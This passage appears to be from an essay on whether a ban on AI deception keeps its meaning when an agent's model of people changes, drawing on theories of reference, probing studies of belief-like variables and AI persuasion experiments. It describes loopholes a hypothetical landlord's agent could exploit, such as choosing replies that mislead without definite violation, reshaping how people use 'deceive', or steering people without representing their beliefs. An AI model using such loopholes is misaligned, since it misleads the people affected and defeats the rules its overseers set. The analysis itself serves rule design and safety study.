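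Suppose scientists find two states in the tenant that fit folk psychology's account of belief equally well. One guides what she says about the boiler and the other guides what she does about it. On Lewis's 1972 theory, "belief" would then refer to nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons. The ban would therefore forbid nothing, but the tenant's having two belief-like states instead of one seems a poor reason to let the agent mislead her.

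Hartry Field offered an alternative in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). His example is the word "mass" as Newtonian physicists used it. Relativity distinguishes an object's proper mass, which doesn't depend on its speed, from its relativistic mass, which increases with speed. Newtonians thought that mass doesn't change with speed, which is true only of proper mass, and that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field concluded that their word partially referred to both.

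On Field's account, a sentence containing such a word is true if it is true on both readings and false if it is false on both. If the readings disagree, the sentence is neither true nor false. Applying this to the tenant means asking whether each of her two states is false.

A word can also have two successors in a simpler way. "Jade" turned out to cover two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and a stone is jade if it is either. If "belief" works like "jade", the tenant has a false belief whenever either of the two states is false.

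The table shows how the two models differ, assuming that her words and acts each reveal the state that guides them and that the agent intended any error.

| What she says after the reply | What she does | If "belief" is like "mass" | If "belief" is like "jade" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone inspected the boiler | Signs without asking for a certificate | Deceived | Deceived |
| Someone inspected the boiler | Won't sign without a certificate | Neither true nor false that she was deceived | Deceived |
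| She doubts that anyone did | Signs without asking for a certificate | Neither true nor false that she was deceived | Deceived |
| She doubts that anyone did | Won't sign without a certificate | Not deceived | Not deceived |

The original tenant is in the top row, so the agent deceived her on either model. The third row is more worrying, because the agent gets its lease without definitely deceiving anyone. An agent that avoided only definite violations would have reason to look for replies that change what people do but not what they say. The drafter can prevent this by choosing the "jade" model.

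### Why Stich gave up eliminativism

In their 1990 paper, Ramsey, Stich and Garon suggested that the right theory of reference lay somewhere between the simple description theory and Lycan's view. A year later, Stich had come to think that no theory of reference was right for words in seriously mistaken theories.

He began with how philosophers test theories of reference. Suppose the biblical story of Jonah grew out of tall tales about an ordinary man, and somebody else really survived three days inside a great fish. A description theory implies that "Jonah" refers to the survivor, but philosophers intuitively judge that it refers to the ordinary man. If such intuitions come from a tacit theory of reference, that theory may not cover every case.

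To check whether a word keeps its referent, Stich suggests imagining scientists rejecting one part after another of a theory you accept, and asking at each step whether the theory's central word still refers to anything. With belief, one might imagine learning that people don't store beliefs separately, then that the state guiding speech differs from the one guiding action, and then that neither lasts more than a minute. Stich reports that most people who try this often lose any clear intuition once the theory seems badly wrong.

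If Stich is right, and folk psychology is as bad as eliminativists say, "belief" would neither clearly refer nor clearly fail to refer, so the claim that there are no beliefs would be neither true nor false. Stich admits that this depends on an empirical claim about people's intuitions, which he didn't have enough data to defend fully.

His argument can't apply to every discredited theory, since most people are quite sure that "demon" refers to nothing. But the argument does make it harder for an agent to conclude that the ban is empty just because folk psychology contains serious mistakes. The ban may still not definitely apply to anything, though, and an agent that allows itself anything not definitely forbidden could exploit this as easily as it could exploit an empty ban.

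Stich also argued that even a definite answer would be uninteresting. The connection between "Rebecca" and his daughter is very different from the connection between "quark" and quarks, and he thinks only our intuitions group them as reference. One could group such connections differently and get another relation, which he calls REFERENCE*. "Belief" might pick out plenty of states under REFERENCE* even if it refers to nothing.

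Papineau agrees with Stich that the question about belief may have no determinate answer, but doesn't support this further argument. The argument also seems less convincing for a rule than for a debate about what exists. If an agent could choose between reference and REFERENCE*, it could pick whichever permitted its reply, so the drafter has good reason to care which relation the rule uses.

### From what words refer to to what exists

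Bishop and Stich later found a more general fault in arguments on both sides. These arguments start with a theory of reference and use it to show that "belief" does or doesn't refer to anything. They then conclude that beliefs do or don't exist, by relying on a principle that looks too obvious to need defending:

Something is a belief if and only if "belief" refers to it.

Bishop and Stich accept the principle but point out that nobody has shown that any particular theory of reference satisfies it. The eliminativist's description theory and Lycan's causal theory can imply opposite answers about whether "belief" refers, so they can't both satisfy it. Some philosophers avoid the problem by treating the principle as all there is to say about reference. But then we have to know whether there are beliefs before we can say whether "belief" refers, so the argument can't use reference to settle whether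 beliefs exist.

This objection is less damaging to someone interpreting a ban. She wants to know which actions the ban's words cover. That is a question about reference, so she doesn't need to take the last step and draw a conclusion about what exists. She still needs some account of what the words refer to.

Some doubt that philosophers' intuitions can supply a theory of reference. Stich describes the main evidence in *Replies to Critics*. Kripke had imagined that a man called Schmidt proved a famous theorem that everyone credits to Gödel, and asked whom people mean by "Gödel" if all they have heard about him is that he proved it. In 2004, Machery and others put similar cases to Americans of European background and to Chinese students in Hong Kong. Most of the Americans gave the answer that fits causal theories, and most of the students gave the answer that fits description theories. Stich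 notes that this was only one study.

In *Against Arguments from Reference*, Mallon, Machery and colleagues cite this variation to argue that philosophers should stop drawing conclusions from theories of reference. Ichikawa and colleagues reply in *In Defense of a Kripkean Dogma* (2011) that the Gödel experiments don't really test causal theories against description theories. Machery, Mallon and colleagues answer that most of this criticism misses their point. In any case, the experiments concerned a personal name, so they are weak evidence about a word like "belief".

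### What fixes the meaning of a rule given to an AI system

The people who write a rule for an AI system can define "belief", train the system on examples or tell it to follow human usage, whereas nobody in particular decided what the word means in ordinary English.

If "belief" in the ban means whatever its writers had in mind, its meaning depends on a propositional attitude. An agent that finds no beliefs in the tenant will therefore find no intentions in the writers either. Stich raises a related problem for Frank Jackson, who thinks that words get their reference from the thoughts they express. Jackson would still have to explain what makes a thought about belief refer to anything.

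The authors can avoid some of this difficulty by writing down the role they want "belief" to name. They can use Lewis's formula, which replaces all the mental words with variables at once and keeps only words that don't depend on folk psychology. In the tenant's case, those might include "question", "certificate", "lease" and "signature". The landlord's agent can still represent these things after an ontology shift, so it can still use the definition to identify what kind of state to look for, though finding that state in a new model is a separate technical problem. The definition would fail if the agent's new ontology also lacked the things the remaining words name.

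Examples are less reliable. Suppose the developers train the agent on 1,000 replies and mark 500 as deceptive. In all 500, someone came to believe something false and signed a document they later regretted. The agent could learn to avoid causing false beliefs, but it could equally well learn to avoid causing regretted signatures. The developers can add cases that separate these two rules, but other rules will still fit the examples. Stich makes this general point against Michael Devitt, who wants to find out what reference is by looking for what clear examples of it have in common. Stich objects that any finite set of examples has infinitely many relations in common.

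The examples can remain usable after an ontology shift if the agent keeps a record of what people said and did, since it can run the old conversations through its new model. But the rule that seems simplest in terms of neural activity may differ from the one that seemed simplest in terms of belief. Papineau recommends excluding artificial candidates and considering only natural kinds or properties. That helps if belief is a natural kind, as Lycan expected. If belief is more like "weed", this restriction may lead the agent to a neater category than the one the developers meant.

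The third possibility is deference to human speakers. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still refers to elms because other people in his community can tell them apart. Description theories can allow for something similar. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis suggests that his term "beech tree" may refer to beech trees partly because they cause him to use it.

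The agent could likewise use "deceive" for whatever human speakers use it for, even if its own model has no entry for belief. To apply the ban, it would predict whether people who knew all the facts would say it had deceived the tenant. It can still do this after an ontology shift, as long as its new model predicts what people say. People who knew about the meter reader and the missing inspection would almost certainly say it had deceived the tenant.

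An agent that defers to how people use the word "deceive" might persuade them that true statements can never deceive anybody, and then follow the usage it had changed. The developers could prevent this by tying the ban to how people used the word when the ban was written. Some cases, such as whether Steffi deceived Paul about the talk on Lewis, would remain open because speakers disagree about them.

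Speakers can also all be wrong. If the agent had deferred to villagers who believed in demons, it would have concluded that their sick neighbour was possessed. With a written definition of the role, the agent can check what speakers say by asking whether anything in the person comes close to filling that role.

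## Whether models trained to predict people come to contain belief-like variables

A written definition of the role that "belief" names helps the landlord's agent only if something in its model of people fills that role. The agent learned from data to predict what people do, so nobody put such a thing there. A belief-like variable is a quantity inside such a model that tracks what a person takes to be true, and altering it changes the predicted behaviour. Researchers have looked for variables of roughly this kind in networks that predict simple machines, characters in stories and people fleeing wildfires.

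### Why prediction might produce one

One hypothesis is that any learner that predicts people well enough will end up with belief-like variables, because what people do depends on what they take to be true. A model that only had to predict whether the tenant signs could treat the reply about the engineer the same way as the rent cut. If it also had to predict how she would react to learning that the engineer only read the meter, it would have to store something that differs between the two cases, and the obvious candidate is whether she thinks someone inspected the boiler.

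Computational mechanics, the mathematical study of what a predictor has to remember, states part of this argument exactly. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) explains that every process has a unique smallest model that predicts it as well as possible. That model distinguishes two histories only if they lead to different futures. It would treat the spoken reply and the email as the same if they had all the same effects, and would distinguish both from the rent cut. This shows which histories a perfect predictor must distinguish, but not how a trained network stores the difference, and a network need not be the smallest possible model.

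The rival hypothesis is that many internal codes predict equally well and few of them contain anything like belief. Ehrlich and colleagues give the example of a help window on a website. A person, an AI system or a long table of stored answers might produce the same replies, so the replies don't show which one produced them. The same goes for a system that predicts the replies.

In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a predictor in the spirit of this rival. They point out that we can predict what someone will do at a crossing if we know that people wait for the green light and then walk, even if we don't know where she is going or what she thinks. Their system, ROTE, takes a person's observed actions, uses a language model to write short programs that would produce the same actions, and gives more weight to the programs that fit best. In a grid world where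 people moved coloured blocks around, ROTE predicted their next moves better than a method that infers beliefs and goals, and about as well as human observers.

This success is less surprising than it sounds, because the players were following ten scripts that the researchers had written, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down. ROTE did better than human observers on some of the repetitive scripts, but the humans were much better at predicting players with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The players could also see the whole grid, so they had little chance to be wrong about it, and a predictor would gain little by separating what they believed from what was true.

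A program can also come to contain a belief-like variable without anyone asking for one. Consider two programs that might predict tenants:

- Program A: sign if anyone mentions an engineer.
- Program B: switch a marker on if anyone mentions an engineer, and off on hearing that he only read the meter. Sign if the marker is on.

Suppose B is 5 bits longer than A and each extra bit halves a program's starting probability, as in the theory of induction that Jha and colleagues cite. A then starts out 2⁵ = 32 times more probable than B. Both programs correctly predict that a tenant who hears only the reply will sign. Now suppose a tenant then hears about the meter and refuses, which has a probability of 0.95 under B and 0.05 under A. Her refusal favours B by 19 to 1. After one such tenant, A is still more probable, by 32 to 19. After two, B is more probable by 361 to 32, or about 11 to 1.

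B's marker is a crude belief-like variable. Whether the learner acquires it depends on its data, because if no tenant in the data ever finds out about the meter, nothing there favors B. Jha and colleagues allow for something like this when they say that if beliefs are dispositions to act, then inferring a person's internal decision states and how they change amounts to inferring her beliefs.

Some researchers have more general reasons to expect different learners to form similar concepts. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that a wide range of learners will find many of the same high-level concepts, because those concepts summarise the information about a thing that matters elsewhere. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues reported that as networks improve, they increasingly represent the same things as similar, even when some were trained on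 pictures and others on text. But the agreement between vision and language models reached only about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference. They also noted that people may be building AI systems along similar lines. And two networks can represent the same pictures as similar without having similar representations of anything as specific as what a tenant believes.

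### Three tests

Researchers can use three kinds of evidence to settle whether a particular model contains a belief-like variable. In decoding, they train a probe, usually a simple weighted sum, to read the variable from the model's internal activity. In a causal test, they change that activity and check whether the model's predictions change as expected. In a test of generalisation, they check whether the same variable still works in situations unlike those where they found it.

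| Test | What to do with the agent's model | What a belief-like variable would show |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Read the tenant's credence from it | 0.9 after the reply, spoken or emailed; 0.4 after the rent cut |
| Causal effect | Set the value back to 0.4 after the reply and change nothing else | The model predicts that she will ask for the certificate again |
| Generalisation | Use the same probe for her brother, or for a remark about the neighbours | The readings still match what each person takes to be so |

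Decoding is the easiest test to pass, because a probe can read off a quantity that the model never uses. The probe can also do much of the computation itself, so careful researchers check whether the same probe succeeds when trained on wrong answers.

### A network that watches two machines

The most exact evidence for the hopeful hypothesis comes from Ehrlich and colleagues, who trained a network to predict machines rather than people. Each machine is an automaton with a hidden state. At every step it takes in a symbol, produces a symbol and may change state, with fixed probabilities. In the main experiment, two automata each took the other's output as input. One had three states and three symbols, and the other had two of each. The network was a small transformer, the kind used in today's language models. It received only the symbols, in sequences of eight pairs, and learned to predict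 the next pair.

An ideal observer would track the probability of each hidden state. Suppose an automaton produces a 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B. An observer who starts out thinking the two states equally likely and sees a 1 should give state A a probability of 0.8. If the automaton then has a one-in-ten chance of switching states, the observer should lower this to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Ehrlich and colleagues call such probabilities beliefs.

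They proved that the observer can track the two automata separately if it starts with no information linking them, because it sees everything that passes between them. Similarly, someone who reads every letter between two strangers can update her opinion of each one without recording how the two opinions depend on each other. Separate records take much less space. The first automaton has 3 possible states, and the second has 4, counting its 2 hidden states and the 2 symbols it may be about to show. A joint record covers 12 combinations and needs 11 numbers, since the probabilities must add up to 1. Two separate records need only 2 + 3 = 5 numbers.

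After training, a linear probe recovered both sets of probabilities with an R² of at least 0.992, accounting for at least 99.2% of their variation. The two sets occupied separate subspaces, or groups of directions in the network's internal activity. But when the researchers swapped the automata's roles, probes reached an R² of at least 0.83 before any training. Even a network with random weights passes on some information about the recent symbols, and a probe can recover a lot from it. The improvement with training is therefore better evidence than the final score. In the swapped version, training reduced the unexplained share of the variation from as much as 17% to at most 0.2%. Probes failed throughout when the target was the probabilities for a different, randomly chosen sequence.

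For the causal test, the researchers took the probabilities for one automaton from another sequence and wrote them into that automaton's subspace. They then compared the network's prediction with what an ideal observer would predict if it changed only its beliefs about that automaton. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original prediction and the ideal one, and smaller edits moved the prediction part of the way. Many of the resulting pairs of probabilities could never have come from a real sequence, so the network can't have just memorised the right response to each pair, which is some evidence that it generalises.

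However, the edits worked well only when the researchers separately worked out how the network encodes the probabilities in its activity. Reversing the probes used to read the probabilities was less reliable, because a probe can pick up directions that correlate with them but have little effect on the output. For some other pairs of automata, the edits didn't work well.

The network could also save memory by keeping its records separate. In another experiment, between two and five automata passed symbols round in a ring, as in the game of telephone. With five, a joint record would need 9⁵ − 1 = 59,048 numbers and separate records only 40. With three or more automata, the network's activity took up almost exactly as many dimensions as separate records would. When Ehrlich and colleagues doubled the network's width from 120 to 240, with three automata, it used about the same number of dimensions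 as before. That is mildly encouraging evidence that a powerful agent with plenty of memory would still keep separate records, though this network is far smaller than the landlord's agent.

### Whose beliefs the network represents

The probabilities in this experiment are the network's estimates of an automaton's hidden state. The automaton itself estimates nothing. Its states aren't about the world, so it can't be mistaken or deceived. A ban on deception depends on what the tenant herself thinks about the boiler. The equivalent of Ehrlich and colleagues' finding would be for the landlord's agent to be 90% sure that her brain was in a certain state. The agent would still have to work out whether being in that state means thinking that someone inspected the boiler. Realists will expect some of the states worth tracking to be beliefs, but an eliminativist can accept every result in the paper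 and say that the brain the agent is tracking contains no beliefs.

The neat separation also depends on the observer seeing both automata's symbols. When the researchers hid one automaton's symbols, the observer's estimates of the two became entangled. In the process they used for this test, the ideal observer then needed about 22 numbers instead of 8, and the networks used 27 dimensions on average instead of 16. A real agent doesn't see most of what its tenants see and hear, so what it stores about the tenant may be mixed up with what it stores about her brother. That would make a probe for her beliefs harder to find.

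Finally, the paper's first theorem shows that one can describe any two streams of data as two agents responding to each other. The proof uses the chain rule of probability. Let *x* and *y* be the two streams. At each step, the joint probability of the next pair is

P(*y* given the past) × P(*x* given *y* and the past)

The first factor can be treated as the rule that one agent follows and the second as the rule that the other follows. This works for the tenant and the landlord, but it also works for daily temperatures and ice-cream sales, so the existence of a description in terms of interacting agents proves very little. Dennett faced a similar problem with the lectern that "wants" to stay where it is, and Ehrlich and colleagues give a similar answer, that the description is worth having when it makes the predictor smaller. Their evidence that the network uses the description is much stronger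 than the theorem. But several descriptions may save space, and which one a network will use remains open. A useful way of dividing up a household might not separate the tenant from her brother.

### Characters in stories

Research on language models comes closer to what the ban requires, because the models read stories about characters with false beliefs. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Zhu, Zhang and Wang trained linear probes on the activity of models reading such stories. According to Ehrlich and colleagues, the probes could detect both what the main character believed and what someone who knew everything would believe. Zhu and colleagues also found that shifting the models' activity along the directions the probes identified changed how well the models answered questions about beliefs.

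A language model reading the boiler case might therefore contain both "she thinks someone inspected it" and "nobody did", the comparison that was missing from the agent's neural model. Bortoletto and colleagues later added control tasks in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2024) and concluded that the probes weren't just picking up accidental patterns, though changes to the prompt could disrupt the representations. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) provides causal evidence from very simple stories in which two characters may not see what the other does. Prakash and colleagues swapped internal activity between stories to trace how a Llama model links each character to an object and its state, then looks up that link when someone asks what the character believes.

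Ehrlich and colleagues also mention reasons for caution from research on topics other than belief. Some networks can pass the usual tests for an internal model of the world even though their internal states are inconsistent. Others start a long piece of reasoning with an accurate model but fail to maintain it. If an agent registered the tenant's mistake when she asked about the boiler but had lost track of it by the time she signed, it would be of limited use to anyone enforcing the ban.

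Wang and Wang (2025), in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, tested generalisation more directly. They trained transformers only on questions about where one character thinks an object is, then asked where one character thinks another thinks it is. With three containers to choose from, guessing would be right a third of the time. In the simplest stories, the models were right 79% of the time, and 69% when the question added a third character's view. In the hardest stories, the figures were 56% and 46%.

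This suggests that the models had learned something reusable about what characters think. But the results concern only the models' answers. When asked what Oliver thinks Jack thinks, a model that just reported what Jack thinks would also be right whenever both characters had seen the same events. Looking inside the models for a separate record of what Oliver thinks Jack thinks would help to rule this out.

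Another limitation these studies share is that their models learned from sentences about what people think, so folk psychology was already in the training data. The studies are evidence that an agent trained on human text will have something the word "belief" can refer to. They are much weaker evidence that prediction alone would produce it in an agent trained on data about nerves and movements.

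### Beliefs inferred from what people did in a fire

Chen, Cova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, trained a model to predict the actions of people who had lived through wildfires such as the Marshall fire in Colorado. From what a person observed at each step, the model estimates six beliefs, including "my home is in danger" and "I might be injured". It also learns which beliefs tend to go together, so the researchers call it a belief graph. It then uses the beliefs to predict what the person did next and whether they finally left. The researchers left survey answers about people's beliefs out of the training and kept them to check the model afterwards.

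The model predicted intermediate actions correctly 84% of the time and final decisions 92% of the time when a small language model supplied the meanings of the sentences. The best of the other methods reached 68% and 78%. The model was worse at estimating what people believed. The researchers compared its estimates with the survey answers by rank correlation, which is 1 if the two put people in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlations for the six beliefs ranged from 0.18 to 0.41. The survey answers are themselves imperfect, since people gave them after the fire, but the correlations are still modest for a model that predicts actions so well.

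A change of prompt shows even more clearly that a model can predict some actions just as well while recovering a belief less well. When the researchers described the situation in the third person instead of the first, accuracy on intermediate actions stayed at 84%, but the correlation for one of the beliefs fell from 0.30 to 0.10. Accuracy on final decisions also fell, from 92% to 84%, so the two versions weren't equally good predictors overall. But someone who checked only the intermediate actions would have missed the drop in the correlation.

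The model also had more help than the phrase "without belief labels" suggests. The researchers chose the six beliefs in advance, from a theory of how people respond to disasters. They also had to determine which way round each variable went. The actions alone can't show whether a variable represents "my home is in danger" or "my home is safe", because a model with the two swapped throughout can predict exactly the same actions. The researchers fixed this by tying each variable to a language model's representation of the sentence expressing the belief, so in effect the variable's direction came from folk psychology.

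Chen and colleagues report that changing the inferred beliefs changes the predicted actions, as expected, because they built the model to predict actions from those beliefs. A causal test is more informative when the network could have made its predictions without the variable, as the transformer in the automata study could have. Chen and colleagues show that one can build a useful predictor around beliefs, which a drafter might well want to do, but not that a predictor will develop belief-like variables without being built to have them.

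### Centaur and human choices

Centaur is a much larger test of how well a model can predict people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz and colleagues built it by further training a Llama language model with 70 billion parameters on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur then predicted the choices of people who weren't in its training data, usually better than the specialised models psychologists had built for each experiment. It could also predict choices after some changes to the experiments, such as a new cover story. After the extra training, its internal activity predicted brain scans of people doing similar tasks more accurately than before.

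These results don't establish that Centaur contains a belief-like variable. The match with brain scans shows that Centaur's internal activity varies with people's brain activity, but it doesn't show which part of Centaur, if any, represents what a participant took to be true. In many of the experiments, people choose between gambles or learn which option pays best, so something like a participant's estimate of each option's value would be a good candidate for the three tests.

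Critics doubt that Centaur's accuracy is good evidence about how people think. Bowers and colleagues found that it could repeat back as many as 256 digits, whereas most people manage about seven. Liu and Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to always give the same answer. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur often kept making the choices typical of the original task. If it had been relying on a representation of what participants took their task to be, the new instructions should have changed its predictions a great deal. Tests of generalisation can detect this kind of failure, which accuracy on familiar experiments hides.

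Centaur also began as a language model, so any information it contains about beliefs may come from text rather than from the choices. To find out what a network learns from choices alone, one would have to train a similar network from scratch on actions, with no sentences about what people think.

### Models of brain activity

Models that predict brain activity are the closest existing equivalent to the agent's neural model of the tenant. In 2025, d'Ascoli and colleagues at Meta presented TRIBE, which takes in a film's pictures, sound and dialogue and predicts how activity across a viewer's brain will change. It won that year's Algonauts competition, in which teams use models to predict brain scans of people watching films that weren't in the training data.

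TRIBE does only part of what the landlord's agent does, because it predicts how a viewer's brain responds to a scene but not how the viewer then behaves. The scans measure changes in blood flow over seconds, in regions that each contain a vast number of neurons, so they leave out most of the detail in the agent's imagined model. TRIBE also gets its description of the film from networks that other researchers had trained on text, sound and video. If a probe found a representation of a character's false belief in TRIBE, that representation might come from the language model that processed the dialogue.

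A film is also a poor way to study viewers' own beliefs. The viewer of a thriller may know that the detective is wrong about the butler, but she doesn't act on anything she is told and seldom finds out that someone has misled her. The simple programs for predicting tenants differed only in how they handled people who learned about the meter. Training would favor a belief-like variable in a model of brain activity for the same reason if the data included people who heard a misleading remark, acted on it and later learned the truth.

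## Whether an agent can steer people without representing their beliefs

Suppose realists are right, and the tenant falsely believes that someone inspected the boiler. She may still not have been deceived on Mahon's definition, because deceiving someone means causing the false belief intentionally. An agent whose model of people has no belief-like variable might choose the reply about the engineer only because it predicts that she will then sign. It would cause her false belief without intending to, and the ban wouldn't cover what it did. This gap is more serious the better an agent can steer people without representing what they believe.

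### Walkers whose beliefs a researcher can edit

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model without belief variables can predict people's behavior but can't support planned intervention. Such a model might predict that people with a certain history tend to visit a certain café. It can't predict where they would go if they believed the café was closed, because it has no variable for that belief that someone could change.

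Doering and colleagues built a model that does. It tracks simulated walkers on a map with 24 destinations, four for each of six activities such as eating and studying. Each walker has fixed preferences and a list of the destinations it believes are open. All 24 are open, so a walker has a false belief whenever it believes one is closed. On each trip, the walker picks an activity, picks a destination for it from the list, and takes roughly the shortest route there.

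The model receives some of a walker's earlier trips and part of the current one. It estimates the walker's preferences and all 24 beliefs, then predicts the destination using only those estimates and the current route. A researcher can therefore change an estimated belief from "open" to "closed" and rerun the prediction.

Doering and colleagues compared this model with one that had the same training, including the training on beliefs, but didn't have to base its predictions on its belief estimates. When walkers had unfamiliar combinations of false beliefs and had covered half their route, the belief-structured model predicted the right destination 34% of the time and the matched model 28%. In a separate set of training runs, the matched model did better, 25% to 20%, and the two were about equal when the walkers had more false beliefs. Doering and colleagues claim only that their model is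 competitive and that its beliefs can be edited.

The edits had little effect. Marking a walker's actual destination as closed lowered the predicted probability of that destination by about 1.5 percentage points for familiar walkers and 2.4 for new ones. In the simulator, a walker never goes to a place it believes is closed, so a model that had fully learned how beliefs affect a walker's choices would have lowered the probability to zero. A version with no belief estimates predicted destinations within one percentage point of the full model, partly because the walkers had few false beliefs, at most five out of 24.

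The researchers also wrote beliefs into the simulator and gave the model the right answers during training, so their results can't show that a model would develop belief variables by itself. Their argument also concerns the effect of setting a belief directly, which the landlord's agent can't do to the tenant and so doesn't need to predict. The agent can only choose what to say, so it needs to predict what she would do if it said "An engineer came last week", and it can do that with a model that goes directly from the sounds she hears to whether she signs. A belief variable would probably help with sentences unlike any in the agent's data, so it is useful for steering but not necessary.

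### Steering people by timing their rewards

An older experiment used an agent similar to the landlord's. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, asked people to choose repeatedly between two squares on a screen. After each choice, a smiley or sad face showed whether it had earned a reward. An artificial adversary decided in advance which squares would carry a reward on each trial, and tried to make people prefer a target square. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't just assign more to the target.

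Dezfouli and colleagues first trained a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, to predict the choices of 484 people who had played without an adversary. They then trained the adversary by trial and error against this network. Finally, they tested the adversary on 157 new people, who chose the target 70% of the time, although the equal rewards might suggest 50%.

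The adversary's main trick was to place the other square's rewards on trials when the person was unlikely to pick it. Suppose someone has an 80% chance of picking the target on certain trials, and the adversary puts all 25 of each square's rewards there. She can expect to find 0.8 × 25 = 20 of the target's rewards but only 0.2 × 25 = 5 of the other square's. If she concludes that the target is rewarded more often, she is wrong, and the adversary has given her misleading evidence.

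The designers did not build into the network or the adversary any assumption that people form opinions about squares. The network received only choices, rewards and what was on the screen. Its internal state may still have come to track how good each square seemed to the person, since that would help predict her next choice. The experiment doesn't rule out that the system contained a belief variable, but it shows that developers can build a system that steers people without giving it such a variable or knowing whether it has one.

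### A persuader that seldom asks

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested OpenAI's o3 in a game that resembles the boiler case, because a persuader wins by choosing which facts to reveal. The persuader and a target discuss three proposals, each of which affects three things, such as the safety of AI systems and the speed of their development. The target doesn't know four of the nine effects. It initially prefers proposal C, but would prefer B if it knew all nine effects. The persuader wants the target to choose A, and the target will do so if it learns two particular facts and doesn't learn two others.

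Guessing rarely works. Someone who reveals six facts at random, with repeats allowed, has a (7/9)⁶ = 0.22 chance of avoiding both harmful facts. If they avoid them, they have a 0.34 chance of including both helpful ones. Their overall chance of success is about 7.5% (0.22 × 0.34), and no other number of random facts does better.

In some games the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in others the persuader had to find out by asking. Moore and colleagues used three kinds of target: a bot that answered questions honestly and followed its assigned values exactly, people playing a role with assigned values, and people with their own values.

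| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3 succeeded | Human persuaders succeeded | Games (o3, human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% | about 200, 202 |
| Rational bot | Shown | 65% | 22% | about 200, 199 |
| People in a role | Hidden | 51% | 34% | 43, 44 |
| People in a role | Shown | 66% | 35% | 35, 62 |
| People as themselves | Hidden | 43% | 37% | 23, 57 |
| People as themselves | Shown | 94% | 54% | 18, 48 |

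Against the bot, o3 did no better than chance when it had to discover the bot's knowledge and values. It persuaded human targets more often than human persuaders did in every condition, but the difference was statistically significant only when o3 could see the targets' states. The experiment with role-players involved 152 people, and the last experiment involved 79. Moore and colleagues excluded many games because the target's first choice didn't fit the target's values, so the 94% comes from 17 wins in 18 games.

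With role-players whose states were hidden, o3 asked what they knew or valued only 0.4 times per game but disclosed 4.4 facts. Human persuaders asked 1.6 times and disclosed 1.9 facts. Moore and colleagues calculated that o3 would have won only 2% of those games, instead of 51%, if the bot had heard the same facts, so something besides the facts must have moved people. Some of this influence was innocent, since the bot always stuck with its first choice when two proposals looked equally good, whereas people may have been happy to oblige the persuader.

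Moore and colleagues conclude that persuading people doesn't require working out their mental states and planning how to change them. That seems right, but it doesn't imply that o3 had no representation of what its targets believed. When o3 could read a list of what the target knew, it used the list very well. They acknowledge that its failure against the bot could also come from poor planning or memory. Human targets also often volunteered the information that the bot gave only when asked.

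*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) had reported much the same pattern with an earlier model, o1-preview. But o3 dates from April 2025, and newer models may be much better at finding out what someone believes. Even so, an agent that can find out what people believe won't necessarily do so when it can persuade them without knowing.

### Persuasion by the number of claims

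Newer models are persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and models that included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Three of the experiments measured how far a conversation moved people's agreement with a British policy proposal, on a scale of 0 to 100. Champion-level debaters moved it 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and the models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional canvassers moved it 6.9 points, and the models moved it 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

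In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

None of the four outcomes was a factual belief. Agreeing with a policy is an attitude, and it isn't mistaken in the way the tenant is about the boiler. A donation is an act, and someone can donate for good reasons or because of a false claim. So the experiments show that AI systems can change attitudes and behaviour, but not how often they deceive anyone.

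The best clue to how the models persuaded people is the number of checkable claims they made, which averaged about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to messages as short and slow as the debaters', the average fell to about 12, and the models did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Listeners could barely tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate.

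If accurate and inaccurate claims persuade people about equally well, an agent that learns by trial and error and is rewarded only for persuasion has little incentive to favor either kind. It could leave people with many false beliefs as a by-product of making many claims, without representing those beliefs or aiming to produce them.

### What the intention clause lets through

Together, these experiments make it plausible that an agent could steer people without representing the particular false beliefs it causes. Such an agent would not violate a ban that applies only to false beliefs it intends to cause. None of the experiments proves, however, that an agent represented no one's beliefs at all.

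The causal-game definition partly closes the gap, because the agent only has to intend the tenant's decision. But it also covers agents that did nothing to cause the false belief.

Keeping Mahon's clause would also give developers a reason to build agents that don't represent people's beliefs. Doering and colleagues could remove the belief estimates from their model and lose almost no accuracy. Under a rule that forbids only intended false beliefs, a landlord might remove them from his agent too. The tenant would be just as wrong about the boiler, but the rule would no longer cover the agent because it couldn't intend her to have a false belief.

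### Judging the agent by what it should have foreseen

The simplest substitute is to drop the intention requirement and forbid any act that causes a false belief. That would forbid honest mistakes and misunderstandings that nobody could have expected. It would be better to forbid only acts that foreseeably cause a false belief, but the drafter must then say who has to be able to foresee it. If the test is what the agent can foresee from its own model, an agent whose model has no belief-like variable can't foresee false beliefs, so the ban again fails to cover it.

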